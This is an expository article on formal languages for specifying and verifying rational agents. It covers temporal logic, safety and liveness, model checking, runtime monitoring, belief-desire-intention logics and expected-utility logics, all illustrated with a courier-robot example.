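# Formal specification languages for verifying properties of rational agents

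## Rational agents, specifications and ways of checking them

A rational agent is a system that chooses its actions to serve its goals or preferences, given what it believes. The term covers delivery robots, air-traffic schedulers and language models that use software tools. A formal specification language is a notation with exactly defined meanings that a designer uses to state what such an agent must or must not do. Because the meanings are exact, a mathematician or a computer can work out whether the agent complies, whereas an instruction in English would be open to interpretation.

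Computer scientists supplied most of the languages, and philosophers and economists supplied the theories of rational choice. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed a logic of time for stating what a program does as it runs, and remarked that the same framework fits programs that drive robots. Singh, Rao and Georgeff explain in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence) that an agent may itself reason in a logic, or its designer may use the logic from outside to specify and verify the agent, even if the agent cannot read formulas. An agent's internal language has to be quick to compute with, because the world changes while the agent reasons. Verification mostly concerns the designer's language, which can be much richer.

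### Two pictures of a rational agent

One picture comes from decision theory. A utility-based agent attaches a number, a utility, to every outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines this quantity as a weighted average, in which likelier outcomes count for more. For an action that can turn out in $n$ ways, it comes to

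$$EU=p_1u_1+p_2u_2+\dots+p_nu_n$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that the action leads to the first outcome, $u_1$ is the utility of that outcome, and so on for the other outcomes.

Suppose a courier robot has one parcel and two routes. The short route delivers on time with probability 0.9, which has utility 10, and ends in a crash with probability 0.1. The long route always delivers late, which has utility 6. The robot's choice then depends on the utility assigned to a crash. If it is −50, the short route has expected utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the robot takes the long route. If it is −20, the short route's expected utility is 7, so the robot takes the short route. The choice switches at −30, where the two routes have equal expected utility.

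Both cases rank the outcomes in the same order, with on time first, then late, then a crash, and differ only in the size of the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, the walker should take the umbrella (an expected utility of 5 against 4). If those values are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker should leave it at home (4.4 against 4). Anyone who specifies a utility-based agent therefore has to fix the numbers and not just their order. However, multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, never alters a choice.

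*Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of what it means to choose well given one's ends. The theory has four standing difficulties: infinite values, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities are likely to cause engineers the most trouble, because somebody has to come up with figures like the courier's 0.1.

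The other picture explains an agent's actions by its beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) drew on earlier work by the pair and others, and argued for this picture using the example of an air-traffic management system. The wind can shift while the system is still calculating the best landing sequence, or while the aircraft are flying it. If the system uses decision theory, recalculating at every step takes too much time, and carrying out the first answer to the end risks following a plan that no longer works. Rao and Georgeff therefore added intentions as a third component of the system's state. Beliefs hold its information about the world, desires hold its objectives, which may conflict, and intentions hold the course of action it has currently chosen. The system reconsiders that course only when something significant changes. For example, a BDI courier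 might believe that both roads are open, desire to deliver a parcel and intend to take the long route. It keeps to that intention until it learns, say, that a bridge has closed.

Rao and Georgeff gave a method for turning one of these pictures into the other. It starts with the agent's problem as a decision tree, with nodes where the agent chooses, nodes where chance decides, and payoffs at the ends. It then removes each chance node by making one copy of the tree for each possible outcome. The courier's tree becomes two copies, one in which the short route is clear and one in which it ends in a crash. The probabilities of these copies, 0.9 and 0.1, represent the agent's beliefs. The payoffs on the paths represent its desires, and the path with the best expected utility represents its intention. No information has been lost so far. To get a workable logic, however, Rao and Georgeff then reduced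 all probabilities and payoffs to yes or no, so that the agent either believes something or does not. After that step, the courier can still believe that a crash is possible, but it cannot distinguish a risk of 0.1 from a risk of 0.5.

Each copy of the tree is a possible world, one complete way things could be. A logic of belief links every world to the worlds that the agent cannot rule out from there. The agent believes a statement when it is true in all of those worlds. The courier does not believe that the short route is safe, because one world it cannot rule out contains a crash. "The agent believes that" is a modality, an operator that qualifies a whole statement. The BDI logics add similar operators for desire and intention.

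### Traces, safety and liveness

A state is a snapshot of everything about a system that matters for the purpose at hand. Pnueli described a system by its set of states, its initial state and a relation that fixes which states may follow which. A trace is one complete run, written as a sequence of states. The courier has three traces: depot, short route, delivered; depot, short route, crashed; and depot, long route, delivered late.

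*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of traces. A program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. The paper makes finite traces infinite by repeating the last state forever, so programs that stop need no separate treatment. A specification is then a precise statement, in a formal language, of which traces are acceptable.

Two kinds of property matter most. A safety property means that nothing bad happens. More precisely, every trace that violates the property does so by some definite point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. "The robot never crashes" is a safety property. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, and every finite beginning of a trace has some continuation that satisfies it. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" is a liveness property, because however long the robot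 has taken, it could still deliver the parcel later. "Deliver by five o'clock" is a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen, because a missed deadline can't be repaired by a later delivery.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement "keep the parcel locked until you reach the customer, and do reach the customer" combines the safety property of never unlocking the parcel early with the liveness property of eventually reaching the customer. The split is useful because safety and liveness properties need different kinds of proof.

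Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the most common language for writing such properties. It takes ordinary logic, with ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", and adds operators for time, chiefly □ ("at this and every later moment") and ◇ ("now or at some later moment"). Three formulas cover most of what anyone wants from the courier:

- □¬crash: the robot never crashes.
- ◇delivered: the robot delivers at some point.
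- □(request → ◇delivered): after every request, a delivery follows sooner or later.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, and a system satisfies the formula only if all its traces do. The definitions need adjusting for finite traces. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite-trace version of LTL for language-model agents because such an agent's plan is a finite list of actions.

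LTL cannot express the courier's probability of 0.1. The formula □¬crash fails if a crash occurs on even one trace, however unlikely that trace is. Reasoning about probabilities requires a model that contains them, such as a Markov decision process, and a logic that can express them.

### A perfect maximiser can crash

If a crash has a utility of −20, the courier robot takes the short route and crashes one time in ten. It computes the expected utilities correctly and chooses the larger. A proof that it always does so would be valid, even though the robot violates □¬crash.

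Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, measures safety and performance separately. A safety envelope is a set of states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goals. Regret is the gap between the value an agent achieves and the value the best possible policy would achieve, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The −20 courier has zero regret against the best policy for these odds, but it leaves the envelope. A robot that never moves from the depot is perfectly safe but has a regret of 7 if staying put is worth nothing.

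An obvious reply is to make the penalty for a crash large enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, worked out how large that is for agents that learn from rewards. In their small example every step costs 1, and the safe goal lies two steps away while the unsafe state lies one step away. If entering the unsafe state costs no more than any other step, the optimal policy is to walk straight into it, because that ends the bill sooner. Their general formula for a sufficient penalty is

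$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards, $D$ is the longest expected time to finish, and $C$ measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. Any penalty harsher than this makes the optimal policy a safe one.

For the courier, counting each route as one step and using only the rewards for delivery, the formula gives (6 − 10) × 1/0.1 = −40. This penalty is larger than necessary, since the robot already switches at −30. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present their value as an exact threshold, but the courier example suggests that it is better read as a sufficient one. In their experiments, larger penalties also slowed learning. They call a policy "safe" if it makes unsafe states as unlikely as possible, which does not always mean impossible. The courier can reduce the probability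 of a crash to zero because a crash-free route exists. If every road carried some risk, no penalty would make □¬crash true of a robot that sets out.

A designer therefore has to prove both that the agent maximises its utility and that its behaviour stays within the specification. The two can be linked, as they are at −50, but the link depends on the particular numbers and has to be part of the proof.

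### Proof, model checking and monitoring

There are three main ways to check a specification, apart from ordinary testing. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of the robotics literature, groups its material under these three and combinations of them.

**Proof** takes a mathematical description of the system and the property, and produces an argument that covers every possible run, even for systems with infinitely many states. For a property that must always hold, Pnueli gives the standard method, induction, which shows that the property holds at the start and that no transition can break it. For the −50 courier, the induction step fails on "not crashed", because a robot on the short route has not crashed but may do so at the next transition. The prover has to strengthen the claim to "not crashed and not on the short route". That holds at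 the depot. The robot's rule for choosing preserves it, since 4 is less than 6, and the long route leads only to a delivery. Liveness needs a different argument, typically based on a quantity, such as the number of streets left to travel, that falls with every step and cannot fall for ever. Finding the strengthened claim or the falling quantity usually takes human skill. A proof assistant, software that checks each step, can confirm the result, but a failed attempt at a proof doesn't show whether the property holds.

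**Model checking** takes a model of the system, normally with finitely many states, and a formula, and returns either "yes" or a trace that violates the formula. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes the usual technique. The tool translates the negation of the formula into a small machine that accepts exactly the traces that violate the formula, runs it alongside the model, and looks for a trace that both allow. For the formula □¬crash, a model checker returns the trace "depot, short route, crashed" for the −20 courier and "yes" for the −50 courier. The search is automatic, but the number of states can become too large to search. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts about a robot and its surroundings already produce over a billion states.

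**Runtime monitoring** checks a formula against the single trace that the real system has produced so far. It needs no model of the system, so it also works on software whose internals nobody can inspect. Leucker and Schallhart require three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. A monitor should answer "true" or "false" as soon as no continuation of the trace could change the answer, and not before. For □¬crash, the verdict is inconclusive until a crash makes it false, and it can never become true. For ◇delivered, the verdict is inconclusive until delivery makes it true, and it can never become false. For □(request → ◇delivered), the verdict is always inconclusive, because a later delivery could still satisfy any pending request and a later request could still go unanswered.

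A monitor that reports a crash only as it happens is little help. It is more practical to monitor a stricter condition that would be violated earlier, such as "never turn into the short route", and to let the monitor block the turn. Foster recommends this arrangement for agents whose plans nobody can list in advance. Developers put the essential rules in a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent and verify that mechanism instead of the agent.

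### Three links that can fail

A positive result from any of these methods does not by itself establish how a robot will behave in a street.

The first link is between the logic and the program. In *Exploring the Future with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Fisher and Ghidini (2008) ask how to be sure that a program implements its logical specification. The term "crash" may correspond to a sensor reading, but it is much less clear which program variables correspond to "believes". A definite answer to that question is called computational grounding.

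Leucker and Schallhart observe that proofs and model checks tend to examine a model rather than the program itself, because the real implementation would be too large to handle, and that the implementation may behave slightly differently from the model. For example, a model in which the courier picks its route once, at the depot, gives no information about a program that picks again at every junction.

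The last link, from tool to world, depends on the environment model, the assumptions that a verification makes about everything outside the agent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example property that an agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A robot with a faulty position sensor can satisfy this property without reaching the goal. The proof about the −50 courier has the same weakness, since it assumes that nobody ever crashes on the long route. Leucker and Schallhart advise checking such assumptions with a monitor while the system runs.

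## Logics of belief, desire and intention

LTL can express that the courier delivers its parcel, but not that it believes the bridge is open or intends to take the long route. Most logics that can express such attitudes model belief using possible worlds. Intention proved harder to model, and the main theories differ mostly in how they treat it.

### What a theory of intention has to explain

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that beliefs and desires alone cannot explain how people decide what to do. In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) summarise his view that a desire only potentially influences conduct, whereas an intention controls it. Agents need intentions because their time is short, as the air-traffic example illustrated. An agent that cannot replan at every moment has to settle some questions in advance and reason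 from those decisions.

A formal theory therefore has to reproduce several features of intentions:

- An intention sets the agent a problem. Having settled on the long route, the courier has to work out where to recharge.
- It filters later options. The courier stops considering errands that it could only run on the short route.
- The agent keeps track of its attempts and tries again when one fails.
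- It gives up the intention once it has succeeded, once it believes success is impossible, or once the larger aim behind the intention has gone.
- It does not have to intend everything that it expects to result.

The filter is more than a consistency test, because a decision can change what the agent believes. A courier that believes it will be at the depot at noon can still decide to be across town then. Intentions also start vague and become more detailed. For example, "deliver today" becomes "take the long route", and then a list of turns.

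### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Bratman held that intention is not reducible to belief and desire. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) nevertheless defines it in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising, and give the definition in the slightly simplified form that follows.

Each possible world is a single timeline. Bel p ("the agent believes p") is true if p holds on all the timelines that the agent cannot rule out. For the courier at the depot, there are three such timelines: it takes the short route and delivers, takes the short route and crashes, or takes the long route and delivers late. So the courier believes that it will leave the depot, but not that it will deliver. An agent's beliefs must be consistent, and the agent always knows what it does and does not believe.

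The agent selects the timelines it prefers from those it considers possible. Pref p is true if p holds on all the selected timelines. The courier selects the two timelines that end in a delivery, so Pref ◇delivered is true. Because the agent can only select timelines it considers possible, Bel p → Pref p is always true. If the courier believes that it is raining, then it is raining on every timeline it prefers. The word "preference" is therefore slightly misleading, since Pref covers everything that the selected timelines have in common, whether or not the agent wants it. Unlike utility, Pref also has no degrees.

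An achievement goal is something that the agent still has to bring about:

$$\mathrm{AGoal}\,p=\mathrm{Pref}\,\Diamond p\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Bel}\,\neg p$$

With "delivered" for p, the formula reads: the courier prefers futures in which it delivers at some point, and believes that it has not delivered yet. A persistent goal adds staying power:

$$\mathrm{PGoal}\,p=\mathrm{AGoal}\,p\ \wedge\ \big(\mathrm{AGoal}\,p\ \,\mathsf{U}\,\ (\mathrm{Bel}\,p\vee\mathrm{Bel}\,\Box\neg p)\big)$$

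Here U means "until". The left side stays true up to the moment the right side becomes true, or forever if the right side never does. The courier has the goal of delivering and keeps it until it believes that it has delivered or that it never will.

Cohen and Levesque's own version allows a third reason for giving up, an unspecified condition q. Meyer and colleagues illustrate it with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. When another student opens the door, the first student drops the plan, although he has not climbed the wall and still could. The definition is too rigid without some such condition, but because q is unspecified, it leaves open what counts as a good reason to give up.

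Intention adds the agent's own action:

$$\mathrm{Intend}\,p=\mathrm{PGoal}\,p\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Bel}\,\Diamond\,\exists a\,\mathrm{Happ}_a\,p$$

$\mathrm{Happ}_a\,p$ means that the agent is about to perform action $a$ and that $p$ is true afterwards. The courier intends to deliver if delivering is its persistent goal and it believes that some future action of its own will achieve that goal.

That is a demanding condition. A courier that cannot rule out a crash does not intend to deliver, because on the crash timeline no action of its ever delivers the parcel. A courier that has ruled out the short route does intend to deliver. The original definition asks for confidence only at the last moment. For an action a, it runs:

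$$\mathrm{Intend}\,a=\mathrm{PGoal}\ \mathrm{Done}\big((\mathrm{Bel}\ \mathrm{Happens}\,a)?\,;\,a\big)$$

The question mark stands for a test and the semicolon for "followed by". The courier robot has the persistent goal of having done a right after believing that it was about to do a. The belief requirement rules out accidents, so if the parcel falls off the robot at the right door, the robot has not carried out an intention to unload it.

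### Side effects

A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that the filling will hurt, does not intend to be in pain. This difference between intended and expected effects matters for machines because they act to achieve what they intend. Suppose a courier robot believes that a trip will drain its battery. If it also intended to drain the battery, and arrived with half its charge left, it would have to keep driving until the battery was empty.

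In this logic, an agent can intend p and believe that p implies q without intending q. For example, a patient may intend to have a tooth filled and believe that the filling will hurt, without intending the pain. He prefers futures that contain pain, because every future with a filling that he considers possible is painful. But if he later heard of an anaesthetic, he would drop the pain as a goal without believing that he had achieved it or that it was impossible, so the pain is not a persistent goal.

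This solution works only if the belief can change. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) pointed out that a patient who never stops believing that fillings hurt cannot avoid the side effect. According to Meyer and colleagues, Su and others avoided the problem with a different semantics for preference, but it allowed an agent to prefer "p and q" without preferring p and preferring q.

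A related flaw comes from Bel p → Pref p. Before dawn, an agent that expects the sun to rise has the sunrise as an achievement goal, and may even intend it. *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009) gives the example of someone who has breakfast immediately before the sun comes up. This meets the definition of intention, which requires only that the agent act just before the result they expect, not that the action cause the result.

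### Singh's objections and the repairs

In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh called for a theory that relates commitment to the rationality of limited agents, and found Cohen and Levesque's theory inadequate. He also criticized their theory in 1992 for some odd consequences. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger explain these consequences and try to repair them in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*.

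One consequence is that an idle agent can succeed. The theory assumes that no agent keeps a persistent goal for ever. Suppose the courier has the persistent goal of delivering the parcel, never comes to believe that this is impossible, and is never wrong about whether it has delivered. It must eventually drop the goal, and the definition allows this only if it believes, correctly, that it has delivered. The parcel therefore arrives even if the courier never leaves the depot. Creel and colleagues keep the assumption but add a ban on endless procrastination. A committed agent must at some point form a definite plan and believe that it is carrying it out, unless events have made the goal impossible.

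The courier also cannot intentionally ring a doorbell twice in a row. To intend an action, it must believe that it has not just done that action, but after the first ring it has just done it. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying every intended action to an expected outcome. The second ring has a different purpose from the first because it is for whoever is within earshot now.

Singh also noted that an agent with several intentions must know in advance how their steps will interleave. A courier with two parcels would need to know its whole route before it could intend to deliver either. The repair distinguishes weak intentions, which are commitments to bring something about with or without a plan, from strong intentions, which include a plan for acting now. The courier can then weakly intend both deliveries and plan its route as it goes. Creel and colleagues admit that part of the side-effect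 problem remains, and so does the assumption of logical omniscience, that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

Herzig and Longin, in *C&L intention revisited*, went back to the achievement goal. Suppose the courier has to push a letter through a slot and has no way of ever finding out whether the letter went in. Under the original definition, the courier can have the goal that the letter is inside, yet it can never drop the goal as achieved. Their version is:

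$$\mathrm{AGoal}'\,p=\mathrm{Pref}\,\Diamond\,\mathrm{Bel}\,p\ \wedge\ \neg\mathrm{Bel}\,p$$

The courier now aims to reach a point where it believes that the letter is inside, which it does not yet believe. If it is sure that it will never know, it cannot have the goal. This solves the problem of goals that never end, but it seems strange to say that someone who posts a letter and hopes for the best cannot have the goal.

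Herzig and Lorini then showed that persistence can be derived without a separate definition or the vague condition q. They add rules for how events change the agent's beliefs and preferences. After an event, the timelines the agent considers possible are the earlier ones advanced by that event, and the same holds for those it prefers. From these rules they prove that an achievement goal survives any event that occurs next on at least one preferred timeline, unless the agent comes to believe that it has achieved the goal. For example, the courier's goal survives a traffic jam if a jam occurs next on one of its preferred timelines. If a bridge collapses and no preferred timeline had that event next, the courier has to revise its beliefs or goals.

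To restore the causal link, Herzig and Lorini require the agent to believe that neither other agents nor nature will bring about the result unless it acts. The person having breakfast then no longer counts as intending the sunrise. Others disagreed about how much the agent has to do. Meyer and colleagues describe a proposal by Sadek and Bretier under which the agent's action may only prompt someone else to bring about the result. Sadek and Bretier also discussed a version that requires the agent to use every means that would work. Critics objected that this would commit a traveller to stealing a car during a train strike.

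### Worlds that branch

Rao and Georgeff followed Bratman and gave intention its own operator, INTEND, alongside BEL for belief and GOAL for chosen, mutually consistent desires. They also made each world a tree with one past and a branching future. The branches within a world represent the agent's options, and the differences between worlds represent what the agent does not know.

The two copies of the courier's decision tree, a clear world and a crash world, are worlds of this kind. They differ only in how the short route ends, and the courier cannot rule out either. "Optional" means true on at least one branch from the current moment, and "inevitable" means true on all of them. The courier believes optional ◇delivered, since both trees have a branch where the delivery happens. It does not believe inevitable ◇delivered, because one branch of the crash world ends in a crash.

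Removing branches from these trees gives the goal and intention worlds. The goal worlds omit the crashing branch from the crash world and keep the clear world whole. The intention worlds omit the short route from both. Delivery is inevitable in every remaining tree, so the courier intends inevitable ◇delivered without believing it.

In general, every belief world must contain a goal world as a sub-tree, and every goal world must contain an intention world. Two axioms follow:

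$$\mathrm{GOAL}\,\alpha\rightarrow\mathrm{BEL}\,\alpha\qquad\qquad \mathrm{INTEND}\,\alpha\rightarrow\mathrm{GOAL}\,\alpha$$

They hold for every α that does not assert that something is inevitable. Suppose optional ◇delivered is true in every goal world. Each belief world contains one of those goal worlds, so it also contains a branch on which the delivery happens, and the courier believes that delivery is an option. The argument fails for "inevitable" because pruning branches can make an outcome inevitable when it wasn't before.

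Some goal worlds may lie outside every belief world, because the condition holds in only one direction. The patient can therefore have a goal world in which the filling is painless, even if he believes, and always will believe, that fillings hurt. This solves the side-effect problem completely, but it allows goal worlds that the patient considers impossible. An agent that intends p, and also intends that p implies q, must still intend q.

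Rao and Georgeff add further axioms to form the basic I-system. Under these axioms, the agent attempts any single action that it intends to do now, although the attempt may fail. It knows its own goals and intentions, and it notices what it has done. It eventually gives up every intention. Meyer and colleagues find the axiom about attempts too strict, since an agent may have good reason to wait.

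To get a complete system, a designer adds a rule for when the agent may give up. A blindly committed agent obeys:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)\rightarrow\mathrm{inevitable}\big(\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)\ \,\mathsf{U}\,\ \mathrm{BEL}\,p\big)$$

A blindly committed courier keeps its intention to deliver until it believes that it has delivered. The axioms also require it to drop the intention eventually, so it must eventually believe that it has delivered. If the only bridge has collapsed and the courier cannot deliver, that belief will be false. Blind commitment is therefore a poor specification for any agent that can meet an obstacle.

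For a single-minded agent, BEL p in the last part of the rule becomes BEL p ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p). The courier may then also stop once it no longer believes that delivery is possible. The weaker guarantee is that the courier will eventually believe it has delivered, provided it keeps believing until then that it can. An open-minded agent may stop as soon as delivery is no longer among its goals, for instance because the customer has cancelled.

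In all these systems the conclusion concerns what the agent believes, so actual delivery follows only if its beliefs are true. Rao and Georgeff concede that their proofs never use the axiom linking intention to action, so the results apply equally to an agent that does nothing intentionally. Singh's complaint about the idle courier is much the same. Rao and Georgeff therefore add a theorem about single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and, in a world without surprises, keep their beliefs.

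Branching time also resolves McDermott's "Little Nell" problem. A rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger. Because he is confident in his plan, he concludes that she will be safe and drops the intention as unnecessary. If the future is a single line on which she is safe, his mistake is hard to identify. If time branches, he believes only that she is safe on the branches where he carries out the plan, so he has no reason to abandon it.

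### Does belief imply goal, or goal belief?

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent has as a goal whatever it believes, whereas in Rao and Georgeff's it believes whatever it has as a goal. Meyer and colleagues call this contrast confusing and trace it to the two models of time. Rao and Georgeff's axiom mostly means that the courier does not pursue a delivery it considers impossible. Cohen and Levesque get the same result by selecting preferred timelines from those the agent considers possible.

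Much of the conflict is therefore about terminology, but the theories do differ on the sunrise, which is a goal in the timeline theory and need not be one in the tree theory. Sadek proposed a compromise in which the preferred worlds only have to overlap with the believed ones, so the agent never prefers the opposite of what it believes but does not have to prefer everything it believes.

The theories also differ in how well they capture Bratman's asymmetry thesis, which holds that it is irrational to intend to deliver while believing that you won't, but rational to intend to deliver without being sure that you will. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff judged that the timeline theory captures part of this thesis but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved. Their own theory solved those problems but captured only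 a weak form of the thesis, so they combined ideas from both. In *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017) still found no agreed logical account of intention, and noted that few of the formal theories deal with how an agent revises its intentions.

### KARO: abilities and opportunities

In the mid-1990s van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer developed KARO, whose name stands for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. It builds on dynamic logic, a logic of programs. The formula ⟨a⟩p means that the agent has the opportunity to perform action a with p as the result. A separate operator, A a, means that the agent is able to perform a. If the battery is flat, the courier lacks the ability to cross the bridge; if the bridge has collapsed, it lacks the opportunity. The other notions follow step by step, with K for "the agent knows that":

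$$\mathrm{Can}(a,p)=K\big(A\,a\wedge\langle a\rangle p\big)$$

$$\mathrm{I}(a,p)=\mathrm{Can}(a,p)\wedge K\,\mathrm{Goal}\,p$$

The courier can deliver by crossing the bridge if it knows that it has the ability and opportunity to cross and that crossing would result in delivery. Delivery is a goal if it has not happened yet, the courier desires it, and some sequence of actions within its power would achieve it. The courier intends to cross if it can deliver that way and knows that delivery is its goal. Knowledge in KARO is always true, so an agent intends only what it really can do. A courier that wrongly thinks the bridge is open therefore does not intend to cross it, although people would normally say that it could.

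KARO treats commitment as an entry on the agent's agenda, with special actions for adding and removing entries. The courier cannot remove the crossing from its agenda while it intends to cross the bridge, but it can once it no longer knows that the crossing is possible. Meyer and colleagues argue that this makes persistence easier to compute, because it involves checking the agent's present state instead of a claim about an endless future. Commitments to longer plans progress step by step, much as a program runs. An agent committed to "a, then b" is committed to a, and knows that after a it will be committed to b.

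Wooldridge's Logic of Rational Agents (LORA, 2000) combines the beliefs, desires, intentions and branching time of Rao and Georgeff's logic with the actions of dynamic logic and quantifiers such as "every" and "some". A designer can use it to write "for every parcel, the courier intends to deliver it" as a single formula, even if the number of parcels is unknown.

### Axioms and computational cost

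A logic has a sound and complete axiomatisation if a list of axioms and rules yields exactly the formulas that are true in all the logic's models. A logic is decidable if a program can always work out whether a given formula is satisfiable, meaning true in at least one model. Satisfiability is worth checking before building an agent, since no agent can meet an unsatisfiable specification.

According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), nobody ever investigated the axiomatisation or computational complexity of Cohen and Levesque's full logic, because the logic was too complicated. Herzig and Longin gave a complete axiomatisation of a simplified version without quantifiers, and Herzig and Lorini gave one for their own version, which leaves out "until". Herzig and Lorini conjectured that satisfiability in their version is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory needed to decide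 it grows exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case.

*Decision procedures for BDI logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1998) gives sound and complete axiomatisations for a family of branching-time BDI logics, and a tableau method for deciding satisfiability. The method breaks a formula into simpler cases and tries to build a model from each. If every case ends in a contradiction, the formula has no model. Even with belief, desire and intention added, the worst-case complexity is no greater than that of the underlying temporal logic. It is exponential time for BDI logics based on CTL, a widely used branching-time logic, and polynomial memory for those based on linear time.

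Schmidt and Tishkovsky proved completeness and decidability for a logic with actions, knowledge and motivational attitudes, which is similar in scope to KARO. They also showed that every satisfiable formula has a small model. Because LORA has quantifiers, it has neither a complete axiomatisation nor a decision procedure.

Model checking takes much less computation than satisfiability because the model is given. For a branching-time logic like CTL, a program works through the formula from its smallest parts outwards and marks the states where each part is true. It marks a state with BEL p if p is true in all the worlds reached by the belief links from that state. This adds one pass over the links for each operator, and the total time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. However, somebody first has to write down which worlds the courier cannot rule out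 and which ones it has as goals, and the courier's program does not list them.

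## Stating expected-utility maximisation in logic and proof assistants

To state that the courier maximises its expected utility, a language needs the 0.1 risk of a crash and the crash's value of −50, both of which the BDI logics leave out. Some languages take these numbers as given and compare weighted averages. Others start from the agent's preferences and prove that suitable utilities exist.

### A logic of expectation

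Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, built a logic whose formulas compare expected values. The basic ingredient is a gamble, such as 10 clear − 50 ¬clear. A statement counts as 1 in the worlds where it is true and 0 elsewhere, so this gamble pays 10 if the short route is clear and −50 if it is not. The term e(γ) stands for the expected value of the gamble γ. The simplest formulas have the form

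$$a_1e(\gamma_1)+\dots+a_ke(\gamma_k)\ge b$$

with whole numbers for the coefficients, and "not", "and" and "or" combine them into longer ones. A gamble on a single statement pays 1 when the statement is true, so e(clear) is just the probability that the route is clear.

The logic has the usual rules for propositions and for linear inequalities, plus five axioms about expectation:

- e(γ₁ + γ₂) = e(γ₁) + e(γ₂)
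- e(aφ) = a e(φ), for a number a and a statement φ
- e(false) = 0
- e(true) = 1
- e(γ₁) ≤ e(γ₂), if γ₁ never pays more than γ₂

These are enough to work out the courier's choice. The long route pays 6 whatever happens, so its gamble is 6 true, with expected value 6. For the short route, let c be the value of a crash. The designer supplies e(clear) = 0.9, which in whole numbers reads 10 e(clear) = 9. Because clear + ¬clear pays 1 in every world, e(¬clear) must be 0.1. The first two axioms then give

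$$e(10\,\text{clear}+c\,\neg\text{clear})=10\times0.9+c\times0.1=9+0.1c$$

The short route is at least as good when 9 + 0.1c ≥ 6, or c ≥ −30, the switching point given earlier. The language has no variable for c, so each crash value needs a separate theorem. The short route's expected utility is 6.1 at c = −29 and 5.9 at c = −31, compared with 6 for the alternative.

Halpern and Pucella proved that their axioms are sound and complete, and that satisfiability is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one may take exponential time in the worst case. Satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic is also NP-complete, so reasoning about expectations is little harder in theory.

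If the probabilities are known, the logic is no more expressive than a logic of probabilities, since every expectation is a weighted sum of probabilities. It is more expressive when the probabilities are not known exactly. Suppose the designer knows only that the crash risk lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The term e(γ) can then stand for the lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value that any probability in that range gives. The first axiom weakens from "=" to "≥". For example, the lower probabilities of a clear road and a crash are 0.8 and 0.05, which add up to 0.85 rather than 1.

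The switching point also moves. A cautious courier that ranks routes by lower expectation abandons the short route once a crash is worse than −10, while an optimistic courier that ranks them by the highest allowed expectation keeps to it until a crash is worse than −70. The exact figure of −30 depends on someone having supplied the probability of 0.1.

The logic has no operator for actions, so the designer has to connect the comparison to the courier's behaviour by hand:

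$$e(10\,\text{clear}-50\,\neg\text{clear})<e(6\,\text{true})\ \rightarrow\ e(\text{takesLong})=1$$

If the long route has the higher expected utility, the courier takes it with probability 1. This is a specification, not a law of the logic, so a program that calculates badly will violate it. It also assumes that the state of the short road is independent of the courier's choice. If driving on the road made a crash more likely, the designer would need separate statements about what would happen on each route. The specification covers only one choice, and properties of the rewards accumulated over a run need a model of a decision process.

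### Lotteries and preferences in Lean

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 derives utilities, such as 10, 6 and −50, from an agent's preferences among gambles. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalises the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises it in Lean 4, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language.

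In Li's version, a lottery over a finite set of outcomes is a function that gives each outcome a probability, packaged with a proof that the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. Lean will not accept the function without the proof. If the outcomes are on time, late and crash, the short route is the lottery (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the long route is (0, 1, 0). Two lotteries can be mixed:

$$\mathrm{mix}(p,q,\alpha)=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q$$

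The mixture of lotteries p and q gives p with probability α and q otherwise. Forming it requires a proof that α lies between 0 and 1, and Li shows that the result is also a lottery.

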